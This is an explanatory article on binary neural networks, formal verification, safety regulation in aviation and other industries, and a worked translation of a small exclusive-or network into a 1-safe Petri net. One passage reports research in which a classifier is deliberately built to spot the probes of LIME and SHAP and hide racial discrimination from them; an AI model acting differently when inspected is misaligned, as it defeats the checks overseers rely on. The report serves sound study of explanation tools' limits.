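# Making neural networks transparent and verifiable with Petri nets and other symbolic representations

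## Binary neural networks, Petri nets and formal verification explained

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, which a computer sets by fitting the function to examples. Engineers have built such networks to classify heart rhythms, find the drivable part of a road and help aircraft avoid collisions. Safety-critical industries want to know why a network gives a particular output and whether its output will stay within safe limits on untested inputs. Anyone who has the network's file can read every weight, but the weights do not show either of these things.

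One line of research therefore rewrites a finished network as another mathematical object, with exact rules and existing tools for analysing it. The object may be a set of logical constraints, a decision structure such as a tree, or a Petri net, a diagram in which tokens move from place to place as events occur. A team at Newcastle University used Petri nets in two 2026 papers, first *Eventizing Traditionally Opaque Binary Neural Networks as 1-safe Petri net Models*, by Tarraf, Chan and colleagues, and then *From Constraints to Causality*, by Chan, Tarraf and colleagues. Both are about binary neural networks, which are simple enough to work through by hand.

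### Neurons, layers and training

A neuron is a small calculation. It multiplies each of its inputs x₁, …, xₙ by a weight, adds up the products and a constant b (the bias), and so obtains its pre-activation:

s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b

It then applies a fixed activation function to s and passes on the result. A common choice is the rectified linear unit, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves other numbers unchanged. Albarghouthi (2021), in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, gives about the smallest possible example, f(x) = max(0, 2x + 1), with one input, a weight of 2 and a bias of 1. An input of 3 gives an output of 7. An input of −3 gives a pre-activation of −5, so the output is 0. Without activation functions, any stack of neurons would reduce to a single weighted sum.

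Neurons are arranged in layers. The first layer holds the input, the last delivers the output, and those between are called hidden layers. In a fully connected layer, every neuron receives all the outputs of the previous layer. The connections normally form no loops, so the architecture determines how many steps a run takes.

A network is first trained and then run on inputs, which is called inference. Training usually starts with random weights, runs the network on an example, measures the error with a loss function, uses calculus to find which way to move each weight to reduce the loss, moves the weights a little, and repeats this over many examples. Nobody writes down a rule for telling a cat from a dog, so there is no rule to look up afterwards.

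### Networks with only two values

Courbariaux, Hubara and colleagues (2016), in *Binarized Neural Networks*, trained networks in which, at inference, every weight and every hidden activation is either +1 or −1. The activation function is Sign:

Sign(s) = +1 if s ≥ 0, and −1 if s < 0

Binary networks were attractive because they simplify computation. The product of two values that are each +1 or −1 is +1 when they are equal and −1 when they differ, so hardware can replace each multiplication with a one-bit comparison and find the weighted sum s by counting matches. If k of n inputs equal their weights, then s = 2k − n. On MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, the binary networks misclassified 0.96% of test images in one implementation and 1.40% in another, against 0.94% for a conventional network in the same comparison.

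Training still needs real numbers, because each update is too small to flip a weight that has only two possible values. Courbariaux and colleagues kept a real-valued copy of each weight, updated the copy, and used its sign whenever the network ran. The sign function also has a slope of zero everywhere except at its jump, so the gradients passed back through it would be zero. The usual remedy is the straight-through estimator, which replaces the slope with 1 between −1 and +1 and 0 elsewhere.

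In practice, "binary" is used more loosely than this. The 2016 networks took 8-bit pixel values as input and rescaled each sum before taking its sign. *Information Plane Analysis of Binary Neural Networks* (2026) uses 1 and 0 as its two activation values and keeps the inputs and some layers at full precision. Chan and colleagues use a stricter and much smaller example. Their network has two inputs, two hidden neurons and one output neuron, all with values of ±1 and no biases. The weights into the first hidden neuron are −1 and +1, those into the second are +1 and −1, and both weights into the output neuron are −1. There are four possible input combinations, so the network's whole behaviour fits in a table.

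| Inputs x₁, x₂ | First hidden neuron: sum, sign | Second hidden neuron: sum, sign | Output neuron: sum, sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1, −1 | 0, +1 | 0, +1 | −2, −1 |
| −1, +1 | +2, +1 | −2, −1 | 0, +1 |
| +1, −1 | −2, −1 | +2, +1 | 0, +1 |
| +1, +1 | 0, +1 | 0, +1 | −2, −1 |

Every row contains a sum of exactly zero, so the outputs depend on the convention for Sign(0). Chan and colleagues formally define Sign(0) as −1, but their encoding and results use +1, as the 2016 definition does. If Sign(0) were −1, the same six weights would give the opposite output in all four rows.

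### Transparency with every weight in view

Few people would see from a list of the network's six weights that its output is +1 exactly when the two inputs differ (the function logicians call exclusive or). With a million weights, nobody would see what the network computes. A neural network is a "black box" even to its owner in the sense that a person can inspect the whole computation and still not understand it.

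The philosopher Kathleen Creel has given the most useful account of what is missing. Creel (2020), in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, separates three kinds of knowledge that a person may have of a program:

- **Functional transparency** is knowledge of the algorithm, meaning the high-level rules by which the system turns inputs into outputs. For the small network it is the rule "+1 when the inputs differ". A bare list of inputs and outputs falls short of it.
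- **Structural transparency** is knowledge of how the code realises the algorithm. Here, each hidden neuron gives −1 for just one of the two ways in which the inputs can differ, and the output neuron gives +1 if either of them has done so.
- **Run transparency** is knowledge of what happened on one occasion, with the actual data and the actual machine. One row of the table supplies part of it. The hardware matters too: cosmic rays can flip bits in the detectors of balloon-borne telescopes, and nobody could discover that by reading the program.

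Creel mainly argues that a person can have any one of these without the others. It is always possible to trace a program's path of execution, Creel notes, but following one path from input to output may reveal little about the rest. This is a reply to the view, which Creel finds in Paul Humphreys's work, that a computation would become transparent if someone could slow it down and examine each step. For a modest neural network, a patient person could trace every neuron's response to a new image and so predict the classification, but would still not know why the network classifies images successfully or how much each neuron contributed.

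LIME is a program that fits a simple model around a single prediction and lists the few features that mattered most, such as the symptoms behind a diagnosis of flu. Creel counts this as a gain in functional transparency, even though the list doesn't correspond to any step in the network's own calculation.

The argument is directly relevant to Petri nets because their most distinctive product is a step-by-step trace, which provides run transparency. A human reader can also work out the two-input network's rule from four traces, but only because there are just four possible inputs and the reader already knows what exclusive or looks like.

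### Testing and verification

Formal verification aims at a guarantee, which is a different thing from an explanation. The engineer chooses a set X of inputs and a condition on outputs, and the task is to prove the statement

for all x in X, f(x) satisfies the condition

or else to find an x in X for which it fails. *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* (2026) gives the usual terms. The specification is the pair made up of the input condition and the output condition, a verifier is a tool that tries to settle the question, and an input that breaks the specification is a counterexample. The best-known specification is adversarial robustness, which *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) describes as the demand that the output class stay the same for every change of size up to ε around a given input. Others come from the task. A collision-avoidance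 network, in one of Albarghouthi's examples, should turn the aircraft right whenever an intruder approaches from the left.

These demands are necessarily partial. Alan Turing could prove in 1949 that a program computed the factorial function because the factorial has a mathematical definition, but no one has a mathematical definition of a picture of a cat. Albarghouthi concludes that full correctness cannot be verified for most of what neural networks do, and that we must settle for verifying properties that people can state.

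Testing means running the network on a finite list of inputs and checking the results against the specification. A single failure shows that the network violates the specification, but passing every test proves that it meets the specification only if the list covers all of X. Chan and colleagues checked all four inputs of the two-input network, so their test is a proof. Complete testing is infeasible for a network that reads a black-and-white image of 28 by 28 pixels, which has 2⁷⁸⁴ (about 10²³⁶) possible inputs, or for a network with real-valued inputs, which has infinitely many.

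A verifier avoids this problem by reasoning about whole sets of inputs at once. For f(x) = max(0, 2x + 1), the specification might require an output of at most 3 for every x between 0 and 1. When x is in this range, 2x + 1 lies between 1 and 3, and taking the maximum with zero changes nothing, so the requirement holds for all of these infinitely many inputs. Real networks are harder to verify because the calculated ranges become wider than the true ones over many layers, and they may be too wide to prove a property that is true.

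A verifier may therefore finish without an answer. It is sound if everything it reports as proved is true, and complete if it can settle every case given enough time. A verifier that always gave up would be sound but useless. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, describes the scoring at the annual competition for these tools. A correct proof or counterexample earned 10 points, a timeout or an "unknown" earned nothing, and a wrong result lost 150. The large penalty makes sense because one false proof could put an unsafe network into service. Where tools disagreed, the organisers placed the burden of proof on the tool that reported a counterexample, since anybody can check a counterexample by running the network on it.

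Even a sound proof covers only the set X and the condition that the engineer wrote down, and it doesn't make the network's inner workings any clearer. Chan and colleagues' main criticism of verifiers that treat a network as a system of constraints is that these tools establish whether a property holds but show little of how the network computes its result. They propose Petri nets as a complement to such verifiers.

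### Petri nets

Carl Adam Petri's thesis *Communication with Automata*, which Petri defended at Darmstadt in 1962, argued that a theory of computing should start from local actions without a common clock, and it introduced the terms "place" and "transition", as Brauer and Reisig recount in *Carl Adam Petri and "Petri Nets"*. The standard definition appears in Murata (1989), in *Petri Nets*. A Petri net consists of:

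- a finite set P of places, drawn as circles, which usually stand for conditions;
- a finite set T of transitions, drawn as bars or boxes, which stand for events;
- arcs, each running from a place to a transition or from a transition to a place, with a positive whole number as its weight;
- an initial marking M₀, which puts some number of tokens (possibly none) in each place.

Write W(p,t) for the weight of the arc from place p to transition t, W(t,p) for the weight of the arc in the other direction, and 0 where there is no arc. A transition t is enabled at a marking M if every place p holds at least W(p,t) tokens. An enabled transition may fire, though nothing forces it to, and firing changes the marking of every place at once:

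M'(p) = M(p) − W(p,t) + W(t,p)

Murata's example is the burning of hydrogen, 2H₂ + O₂ → 2H₂O, with one place for each substance and one transition for the reaction. The net starts with two tokens for hydrogen, two for oxygen and none for water. Firing the transition leaves 2 − 2 + 0 = 0 hydrogen, 2 − 1 + 0 = 1 oxygen and 0 − 0 + 2 = 2 water. The transition cannot fire again because no hydrogen is left.

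The Newcastle nets use only arcs of weight 1. Such a net might describe a machine that handles one job, with the places *request*, *idle*, *busy* and *done*. The transition *start* takes one token each from *request* and *idle* and puts one in *busy*. The transition *finish* takes the token from *busy* and puts one each in *idle* and *done*.

| Marking | request | idle | busy | done | Enabled transition |
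|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | *start* |
| After *start* | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | *finish* |
| After *finish* | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | none |

The ordered list *start*, *finish* is a firing sequence. A marking is reachable if some firing sequence leads to it from the initial marking, and this net has three reachable markings. None of them has more than one token in any place, so the net is 1-safe and each place can represent a yes-or-no fact. The net would not be 1-safe if *request* started with two tokens.

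The last marking is a deadlock, a marking at which no transition is enabled. Whether a deadlock is a fault depends on what the net describes. Here it only means that the machine has finished its work. Adding a transition that moves the token from *done* back to *request* would keep it running forever.

The machine can never be idle and busy at once. The table shows this by listing every reachable marking, but a shorter argument needs no list. *Start* moves one token from *idle* to *busy* and *finish* moves it back, so the two places together always hold exactly one token, however many requests are waiting. Such arguments are valuable because the number of reachable markings can grow quickly. A 1-safe net with n places can have up to 2ⁿ of them, and Murata warned in 1989 that Petri net models tend to become too large to analyse even for systems of modest size.

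A transition connected to a place by a read arc can fire only if the place holds a token, but firing does not remove that token. If *start* also required a token in a fifth place, *power on*, a read arc would be the natural connection. The Newcastle team uses read arcs in the same way for the fixed weights of a trained network. *Modelling Mutual Exclusion in a Process Algebra with Time-outs* (2021) points out that an ordinary pair of arcs, one taking the token and one returning it, would change the marking in exactly the same way. However, two transitions can read the same token at the same time, whereas they must fire one after the other if each takes the token and puts it back.

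Because of concurrency, the order of a firing sequence does not always reflect cause and effect. Two hidden neurons in the same layer do not depend on each other, so their transitions may fire in either order, and the sequence records whichever order occurred. Petri held that the events of a run should be ordered only by cause and effect, with independent events left unordered. Chan and colleagues call a firing sequence a causal trace, but the arcs of the net are needed to tell which parts of its order are necessary and which are accidental.

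When a network is in Petri net form, an analyst can check a specification by testing which markings are reachable. For example, the exclusive-or network should never give +1 for the inputs −1 and −1, so the analyst checks whether any reachable marking has tokens in the places for those two inputs and in the place for the output +1. If none does, that part of the specification is proved. If one does, the analysis tool can return a firing sequence that leads to it, and the analyst can trace the error one transition at a time.

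## What critical industries require and why neural networks fall short

For decades, aviation authorities have approved flight software based mostly on evidence of how people developed and checked it, without requiring a proof that covers every input. Developers can't provide several parts of this evidence for neural networks, and regulators are still working out what should replace those parts.

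### How conventional software gains approval

The usual reference for airborne software is DO-178C, which the American standards body RTCA published in 2011 and its European counterpart EUROCAE issued as ED-12C. Engineers first assess the safety of the aircraft system and assign its software a level from A to E, according to the worst effect a failure could have. Level A is for software whose failure could be catastrophic, and level E is for software that cannot affect safety. At the higher levels, developers must meet more objectives, and someone other than the author must check the work for many of them.

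The developers then write high-level requirements for the software, refine these into low-level requirements detailed enough to program from, and write the code. For example, if a heater must switch off when the temperature exceeds 60°C, a low-level requirement might name the sensor variable, the comparison and the permitted delay, and a few lines of code would implement it. Trace links connect each level with the next in both directions, so a checker can confirm that every requirement has code behind it and that every piece of code serves a requirement.

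Reviewers compare the code with the requirements, and analysts determine properties such as the longest running time. Testers derive test cases from the requirements, and structural coverage analysis then measures how much of the code those tests executed. At level C the tests must execute every statement. At level B they must also make every decision come out both true and false, and at level A they must also show that each condition inside a decision can change the outcome by itself. Coverage is mainly useful for checking the requirements, although people often treat it as a measure of how thorough the testing is. If no requirements-based test reaches a line, a test or a requirement is missing, or the line should not be there.

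All this is far from proving the program correct. The process works because people wrote the program in small pieces, each for a stated reason, and other people can check each piece against its reason. A supplement, DO-333, lets developers replace some reviews and tests with formal proof, but a proof also has to start from a requirement.

DO-178C is guidance, not law. The European and American aviation authorities accept it as one way to show compliance with their regulations, and an applicant may propose another.

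### Where trained weights break the chain

The two-input exclusive-or network is a small example of the problem. As a program, it consists of a loop that multiplies and adds, a sign function, and a table of six weights. Conventional methods work for the loop and the sign function, because "compute the weighted sum" is a clear requirement and a reviewer can check the code for it. The main requirement, however, is that the output be +1 exactly when the inputs differ, and no line of code implements that because it depends on all six weights together.

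Traceability fails between the high-level requirement and the weights. In all but the smallest networks, training sets the weights, so no engineer has written down why a given weight should be −1 and not +1. The developers could draw one trace link from the requirement to the whole weight file, but a checker would still have nothing to compare the weights against. For tasks such as recognising a runway, even the high-level requirement is hard to write.

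Review fails for the same reason. A reviewer will notice if the heater's code has a limit of 600°C where the requirement has 60°C, but can't tell from reading a neural network's weights whether one of them is wrong.

Structural coverage fails because it is too easy to achieve. When both inputs are −1, the sign function returns +1 for the hidden neurons and −1 for the output neuron, so this one test executes every statement and both of the function's branches, which satisfies even the level A criterion. If the second weight of the first hidden neuron were −1 instead of +1, the same test would still give the correct output with full coverage, but the network would be wrong for both input pairs that begin with +1. Researchers have proposed counting the neurons that a set of tests activates instead of the statements it executes. But individual neurons don't correspond to requirements, so an inactive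 neuron doesn't reveal a missing requirement as an unexecuted line of code does.

Tests derived from the requirements are still useful for a neural network, but they provide weaker evidence than they do for a conventional program. In the heater program, a tester knows to try temperatures just below and just above 60°C, and can reasonably expect nothing unusual at 35°C. A neural network's thresholds are set by training and may not be where the requirements suggest. Fink, Adiego and colleagues point out in *Towards Safe and Robust Neural Network Controllers at CERN* that small input changes can produce unsafe outputs, and that sensor noise can cause such changes as easily as an attacker can.

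A trained feed-forward network with fixed weights gives the same output whenever it receives the same input, apart from small rounding differences between machines. EUROCAE's *WG-114*, the page of its working group on artificial intelligence, attributes "fundamentally non-deterministic qualities" to AI systems, a common diagnosis that is mistaken for networks of this kind. Their problem is that there is no record of why each weight has its value, and fixing the weights does not provide one.

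In Issue 02 of its AI Concept Paper (March 2024), the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) keeps requirements-based assurance for the system as a whole but accepts that the parts that rely on learning need significantly different methods. For these it proposes "learning assurance", which moves much of the evidence from the code to the data and the training process. Developers must show that the data are correct, complete and representative, that the model performs adequately on data it has not met before (generalisation), and that it copes with all foreseeable conditions (robustness). The goal is an adequate level of confidence, and EASA makes separate provision for the risk that remains when nobody can fully open the "AI black box". Werner (2026), in *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation*, notes that EASA does not specify which tools or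 processes developers should use. A solver or a Petri net could therefore contribute evidence, provided the applicant can show how strong that evidence is.

### Aviation rules in 2026

EASA published its first proposed rules for AI in aviation, Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. They set out a general framework for AI that assists or works with people, covering assurance, human factors and ethics. Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA's first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation* describes the scope as data-driven systems. According to Bailey's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence AI Consultation*, the consultation was due to last three months, and EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to carry the framework into the rules for each area of aviation. Ryan's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (2026) reported on 10 September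 that comments had closed in March, but that EASA had not yet published its responses or the second proposal.

An NPA is not legally binding; binding rules would come from amendments to existing EU regulations. EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, the terms of reference for the project, lists the regulations the agency intends to amend, which cover areas from initial airworthiness to the licensing of air traffic controllers.

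EASA (2026) released Proposed Issue 03 of the Concept Paper for comment in June, with a deadline of 12 August. It adds reinforcement learning (in which a system learns by trial and error), symbolic AI, and "advanced automation" that may run without a person present. Waller, in *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, defines the symbolic approach as solving problems by drawing inferences from a logic or knowledge base. Interest in this approach comes partly from safety rules. EASA had already observed in Issue 02 that some applicants were returning to knowledge-based methods because of high safety standards.

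A Petri net translated from a trained neural network is symbolic, but its content still comes from the training data, so the questions about those data remain. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a summary by the blogger mefby, indicates that EASA's draft does not exempt symbolic systems either. According to the summary, EASA distinguishes them from ordinary hand-written rules because a reasoning engine draws its own inferences, and it proposes a parallel form of assurance for the knowledge base. The summary also says that, as a substitute for traceability, developers declare the conditions in which the system may operate and show that each output arose within them.

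The aerospace industry's own standard for machine learning is late. SAE International, an engineering standards body, and EUROCAE have worked together on AI since 2019. Their statement of concerns, SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021), examined existing aerospace standards against the needs of machine learning. The standard meant to fill the gaps is numbered ARP6983 by SAE and ED-324 by EUROCAE. The committee's August 2025 slides, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), gave June 2026 as the target for publication. EUROCAE now lists the standard as a draft due on 31 December 2026, with supporting information due in June 2027.

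### Process plants, cars and medical devices

In the process industry, a safety instrumented system is a separate layer of sensors, logic and valves that shuts a plant down when a limit is crossed. IEC 61511 is the functional safety standard for such systems, and Fink and colleagues report that its current version does not consider neural networks for this role. An engineer who wanted to use one would therefore have no recognised procedure to follow.

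The CERN engineers consulted three newer documents: ISO/PAS 8800 for road vehicles, ISO/IEC 24029 on the robustness of neural networks, and the technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469 on functional safety and AI. They report that all three recommend formal methods for high-risk systems. They also describe a division of labour in which a safety engineer states the high-level requirement, a control engineer makes it concrete, and a specialist turns it into a property that a tool can check. These documents come closer to requiring proof than the aviation proposals do, but they only make recommendations, and a technical report contains no requirements.

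Medical regulators put more weight on measured performance. In the United States, makers of the riskiest devices must give the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reasonable assurance that a device is safe and effective, usually with clinical evidence. In June 2024 the FDA and its Canadian and British counterparts issued guiding principles on transparency for devices that use machine learning. Under these principles, makers should tell users about a device's intended use, development and performance, and about its logic where that information is available. The principles are not binding, and they allow for devices whose logic nobody can explain.

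### The EU AI Act

The AI Act is legally binding and has the most general transparency duty of any rule discussed here. According to the European Commission's *AI Act* page, the duty exists because it is often impossible to find out why an AI system has made a particular decision or prediction. The page's examples of high-risk uses include safety components in critical infrastructure and in robot-assisted surgery.

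Article 13 requires providers to design a high-risk system so that the organisations that deploy it can interpret its output and use it appropriately. Providers must also supply instructions that set out the system's purpose, accuracy and known risks and, where applicable, any features that help to explain its output. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Neither article requires a formal proof, and a provider could probably satisfy Article 13 without explaining individual weights.

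These duties do not yet apply. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses that the Act itself lists, such as critical infrastructure, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as medical devices. The regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026).

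The EU AI Act will apply only indirectly to several of the industries that most want assurance. Machinery no longer falls directly under it, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026), although the Commission may add similar requirements to the machinery rules. For medical devices, the Commission may limit the Act's application where medical device law already has similar requirements for AI. In aviation, the Act applies through Article 108, which amends the EU's basic aviation safety regulation, and EASA has responded to the Act's high-risk requirements with NPA 2025-07.

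### Demands for explanation and demands for proof

These documents differ in legal force and also in the kind of evidence they call for.

| Document | Force | Evidence it calls for |
|---|---|---|
| DO-178C | Guidance that authorities accept | Traced requirements, reviews, tests and coverage, with proof as an option |
| EASA Concept Paper, Issue 02 | Guidance | Explanations for engineers and crews, and confidence in generalisation and robustness |
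| ISO/PAS 8800, ISO/IEC 24029, ISO/IEC TR 5469 | Voluntary | Formal methods for high-risk systems |
| FDA transparency principles | Guidance | Information about performance, and about logic where available |
| EU AI Act, Articles 13 and 15 | Law, with duties from 2027 and 2028 | Interpretable outputs, and appropriate accuracy and robustness |

An explanation has to be understandable to the person who needs it. EASA defines explainability as the capability to give people "understandable, reliable, and relevant information" about how an application produces its results, with suitable detail and timing. Engineers and accident investigators want to see the inner workings in detail, while a pilot wants something usable in the moment. A proof, by contrast, has to show that a network meets a specification for every input in a given set, whether or not it helps anyone understand the network. Researchers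 have proved such statements about networks for aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) and about a cooling-tower controller at CERN.

The most popular explanation tools, LIME and SHAP, address only the first demand. LIME, introduced by Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin in 2016, explains a single prediction by running the network on many altered copies of the input. It then fits a simple model, a weighted sum, to the results, with copies closer to the original counting for more, and gives the coefficients of that sum as the explanation.

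The exclusive-or network shows how far such an explanation can go wrong. Take the inputs −1 and +1, for which the output is +1. Let z₁ be +1 when the first input keeps its value and −1 when it flips, and let z₂ do the same for the second. Suppose the original counts fully, each copy with one flip counts half, and the copy with both flipped counts a quarter. The weighted sum that fits best is

g = −1/9 + z₁/3 + z₂/3

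According to this model, both inputs support the output equally. When both inputs are flipped, the model predicts −7/9, but the network's output is +1. If the analyst had weighted all four cases equally, every coefficient would have been zero and neither input would have seemed to matter. The analyst chose the weighting, and no fact about the network determines which weighting to use.

Lundberg and Lee introduced SHAP in 2017. It uses Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its members. Let v(S) be the average output when the inputs in the set S have their actual values and the rest vary. With N as the set of all n inputs, the score of input i is

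φᵢ = Σ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

where the sum runs over every subset S of N that leaves out i. The number of subsets doubles with each further input, so practical tools usually estimate the scores from samples or exploit the structure of the model.

SHAP scores for the exclusive-or network can be computed exactly. The average output is 0. It stays 0 when only one input is known and becomes +1 when both are known, so each input scores exactly ½. The function (x₂ − x₁)/2 has the same output and scores for these inputs, but if both inputs are flipped, it gives −1 while the network still gives +1. Even exact SHAP scores at one point therefore don't determine how a network behaves elsewhere, whereas a specification covers every input in its set.

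Slack, Hilgard and colleagues showed in 2020 that someone can deliberately build a classifier that deceives both LIME and SHAP. These tools test a classifier on altered copies of an input, which often look unlike real data, so the classifier can detect them and give unbiased outputs while discriminating by race on real cases. An approximate explanation can still help a developer find a fault, for instance when it highlights the background of an image instead of the object, but an explanation that highlights nothing suspicious is very weak evidence of safety.

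### The case for proportionate evidence

Many uses of neural networks may need neither proof nor deep explanation. EASA (2026) argues that the effort spent on assurance should match the safety risk and the reliance on the system. If people fully and independently verify a tool's output, the tool may need no qualification. Ryan describes a cockpit assistant that helps crews organise information and compare options, and its maker insists that the pilot still makes the decisions.

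Arithmetic supports this position up to a point. If a system fails with probability p in each hour, the chance of N hours without a failure is (1 − p)ᴺ, or roughly e^(−pN). Testers therefore need about 3/p hours without a failure to be 95% confident that the failure rate is below p. For large aeroplanes, the usual limit for a system failure with major effects is 10⁻⁵ per flight hour, which would take about 300,000 hours to demonstrate, or 300 days for a hundred aircraft each flying ten hours a day. The same fleet would need about 82 years to demonstrate the 10⁻⁷ limit for hazardous failures and more than 8,000 years to demonstrate the 10⁻⁹ limit for catastrophic ones. Engineers do not normally assign failure rates to software, so these figures are only a guide to scale, and they assume that the test hours resemble later service.

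EASA's initial limits are similar. In Issue 02, EASA said that for supervised learning (training on labelled examples) it would at first refuse any AI component with an item at level A or B, the levels for catastrophic and hazardous failures. For unsupervised learning, which uses unlabelled data, it would accept only level D. EASA cited limited operating experience and a lack of accepted methods for the hardest objectives, and said it would revisit the limits as experience grew.

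Monitoring and redundancy make neural networks acceptable for more uses. A network can control a cooling tower while a conventional safety system, built to IEC 61511, trips at 60°C regardless of what the network does. The network's performance then affects the tower's efficiency, but most of the safety case rests on the conventional system. Monitoring during operation can also detect when incoming data drift away from the training data, which testing before approval cannot do.

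This arrangement depends on a simple independent check and a safe state to fall back on. A plant can often reach a safe state by shutting down, but an aircraft on final approach cannot just stop. A second network trained on the same data is not an independent check, because both networks may well fail on the same inputs. Multiplying their failure rates would then underestimate the chance that both fail together. EASA also warns that putting a human "in the loop" is not enough, and that operators may trust a system too much or too little.

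Stronger evidence is therefore most justified where failures are severe, testing cannot show that the network meets the required failure rate, and no simple device can catch a wrong output in time. A proof about the network would be most useful in these applications, which EASA has so far declined to consider.

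## Translating a trained binary network into a Petri net

Chan and colleagues start with a trained network whose weights are fixed. They give every value that can occur during inference its own place and every elementary calculation its own transition. A token in the place "neuron 1, sum 0" means that the first hidden neuron has a sum of 0. To run the network, the user loads an input and lets transitions fire until a token reaches one of the two output places.

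Their worked example is the exclusive-or network, with weights of −1 and +1 into neuron 1, +1 and −1 into neuron 2, and −1 on both connections to the output neuron.

### Building the net from segments

The net consists of small segments, each performing one kind of calculation. An input loader begins each run by selecting one of the four input pairs and putting a token in the place for each input's value. Both hidden neurons use both inputs and consume the tokens they use, so each neuron has to receive its own copy of each token.

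A product segment multiplies one input by one weight. Each factor is either −1 or +1, so the segment has four transitions, one for each combination. The transition t(−1×+1), for example, can fire when the input's token is in the place for −1 and the weight's token is in the place for +1. It takes the input token, reads the weight token through a read arc, and puts a token in the place for the product −1. A trained weight never changes, so only two of a segment's four transitions can fire, one for each value of the input.

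The sum segment has places for −2, 0 and +2, the possible sums of two products. The products can combine in four ways, two of which give 0. A sign segment then has one transition for each sum. The transition from −2 leads to the activation −1, and those from 0 and +2 lead to +1. Another product segment multiplies the activation by the weight on the connection to the output neuron. The output neuron adds the two results in its own sum segment, and a last sign segment puts a token in the place for −1 or +1.

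The designer composes the segments through shared places, which end one segment and begin the next. The team drew the nets in Workcraft, a graphical editor for Petri nets and similar models. Workcraft can replace a shared place's arcs with a text label, which Tarraf and colleagues recommend for readability and which doesn't change the net. Tokens control the order of the steps, without a clock or program counter. For example, a sum transition can't fire until it has a token from each of the two products.

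The complete net for this six-weight network has 66 places and 60 transitions, but any one run uses only a small part of it. Each hidden neuron performs five calculations (two products, a sum, a sign and a final product) and the output neuron performs two, so twelve transitions fire after loading. The rest handle values that arise with other inputs or would arise with other weights. Listing every value in advance is practical for a binary network because it has so few values. Chan and colleagues think the encoding could also suit networks whose numbers have only a few bits, but it does not apply to real-valued weights.

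### The four runs

Suppose the loader selects the inputs −1 and −1. In neuron 1, t(−1×−1) produces +1 and t(−1×+1) produces −1. The sum is 0, the sign transition for 0 gives the activation +1, and multiplying by the output weight gives −1. Neuron 2 has the opposite weights, so its products are −1 and +1, but the remaining steps are the same. The output neuron adds −1 and −1 to get −2, so its output is −1.

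The table lists all four runs. For each hidden neuron, it shows the two products, their sum, the activation, and the activation multiplied by the output weight.

| Inputs x₁, x₂ | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Output neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1, −1 | +1 and −1 → 0 → +1 → −1 | −1 and +1 → 0 → +1 → −1 | −2 → −1 |
| −1, +1 | +1 and +1 → +2 → +1 → −1 | −1 and −1 → −2 → −1 → +1 | 0 → +1 |
| +1, −1 | −1 and −1 → −2 → −1 → +1 | +1 and +1 → +2 → +1 → −1 | 0 → +1 |
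| +1, +1 | −1 and +1 → 0 → +1 → −1 | +1 and −1 → 0 → +1 → −1 | −2 → −1 |

The runs for two −1 inputs and for two +1 inputs pass through the same places from the sums onwards. Once both sums are 0, those places no longer show which inputs the run started from, but the firing sequence does, because it includes the products.

### Why the tie rule matters

Chan and colleagues define Sign(x) as +1 only for x > 0, but their encoding takes Sign(0) to be +1. The strict inequality is almost certainly a misprint, because their description of the encoding cites this definition as the source of Sign(0) = +1, and the same four people (as Tarraf and colleagues) had printed x ≥ 0 in February.

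It would be a costly one for anybody who built the net from the printed definition. The tie rule takes up a single arc in each sign segment, the arc that leaves the transition for sum 0. Redirecting this arc in all three segments reverses the output in every row of the table, for a reason that is easy to prove. Let Sign′ be the version that gives −1 at zero. Then Sign′(s) = −Sign(−s) for every s. If f is the original network and f′ is the same network with Sign′, substituting this into both layers gives

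f′(x) = −f(−x)

For exclusive or, flipping both inputs doesn't change whether they differ, so f(−x) = f(x). Therefore f′(x) = −f(x), and the altered network outputs +1 exactly when the inputs are equal.

Ties are frequent here because the neurons are so small. A neuron without a bias can only tie if it adds an even number of products, since an odd number of values of ±1 always has an odd sum. If n is even and each product is independently −1 or +1 with equal probability, the chance of a tie is

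C(n, n/2) / 2ⁿ ≈ √(2/(πn))

The chance of a tie is 50% for two products, about 8% for 100, and about 3% for 784, the number of pixels in an MNIST image. These figures are rough because the products in a trained network are not independent. Still, a layer of several hundred such neurons would probably contain a tie for most images. An encoding with the wrong tie rule would then give a different value for the tied neuron than the real network does, whether or not the final output changed.

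### Checking the net

Chan and colleagues compared the Petri net with an ordinary software version of the network on all four inputs, and the outputs matched. This proves that the encoding is faithful for this network with these weights. They have not yet proved that the translation is faithful for every binary network.

Faithfulness doesn't guarantee that the network computes the right function. If a programmer had followed the printed definition of Sign in both the software and the net, the two would have given the same wrong output for all four inputs. A separate check therefore has to compare the net with the specification. For this, Chan and colleagues used Victor Khomenko's program MPSAT, which Workcraft's *backend tools* lists as part of the editor's main verification software.

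MPSAT searches for a reachable marking that fits a query. In the notation of Workcraft's *REACH language*, the expression `$P"name"` is true when the place with that name holds a token. With invented place names, the query for an output of +1 from the inputs −1 and −1 is

`$P"x1_neg" & $P"x2_neg" & $P"out_pos"`

The calculation uses up the input tokens, but the marking must still record the inputs when the output appears. A loader can create this record by marking an extra place at the start, as the loader in the February model does for the expected output.

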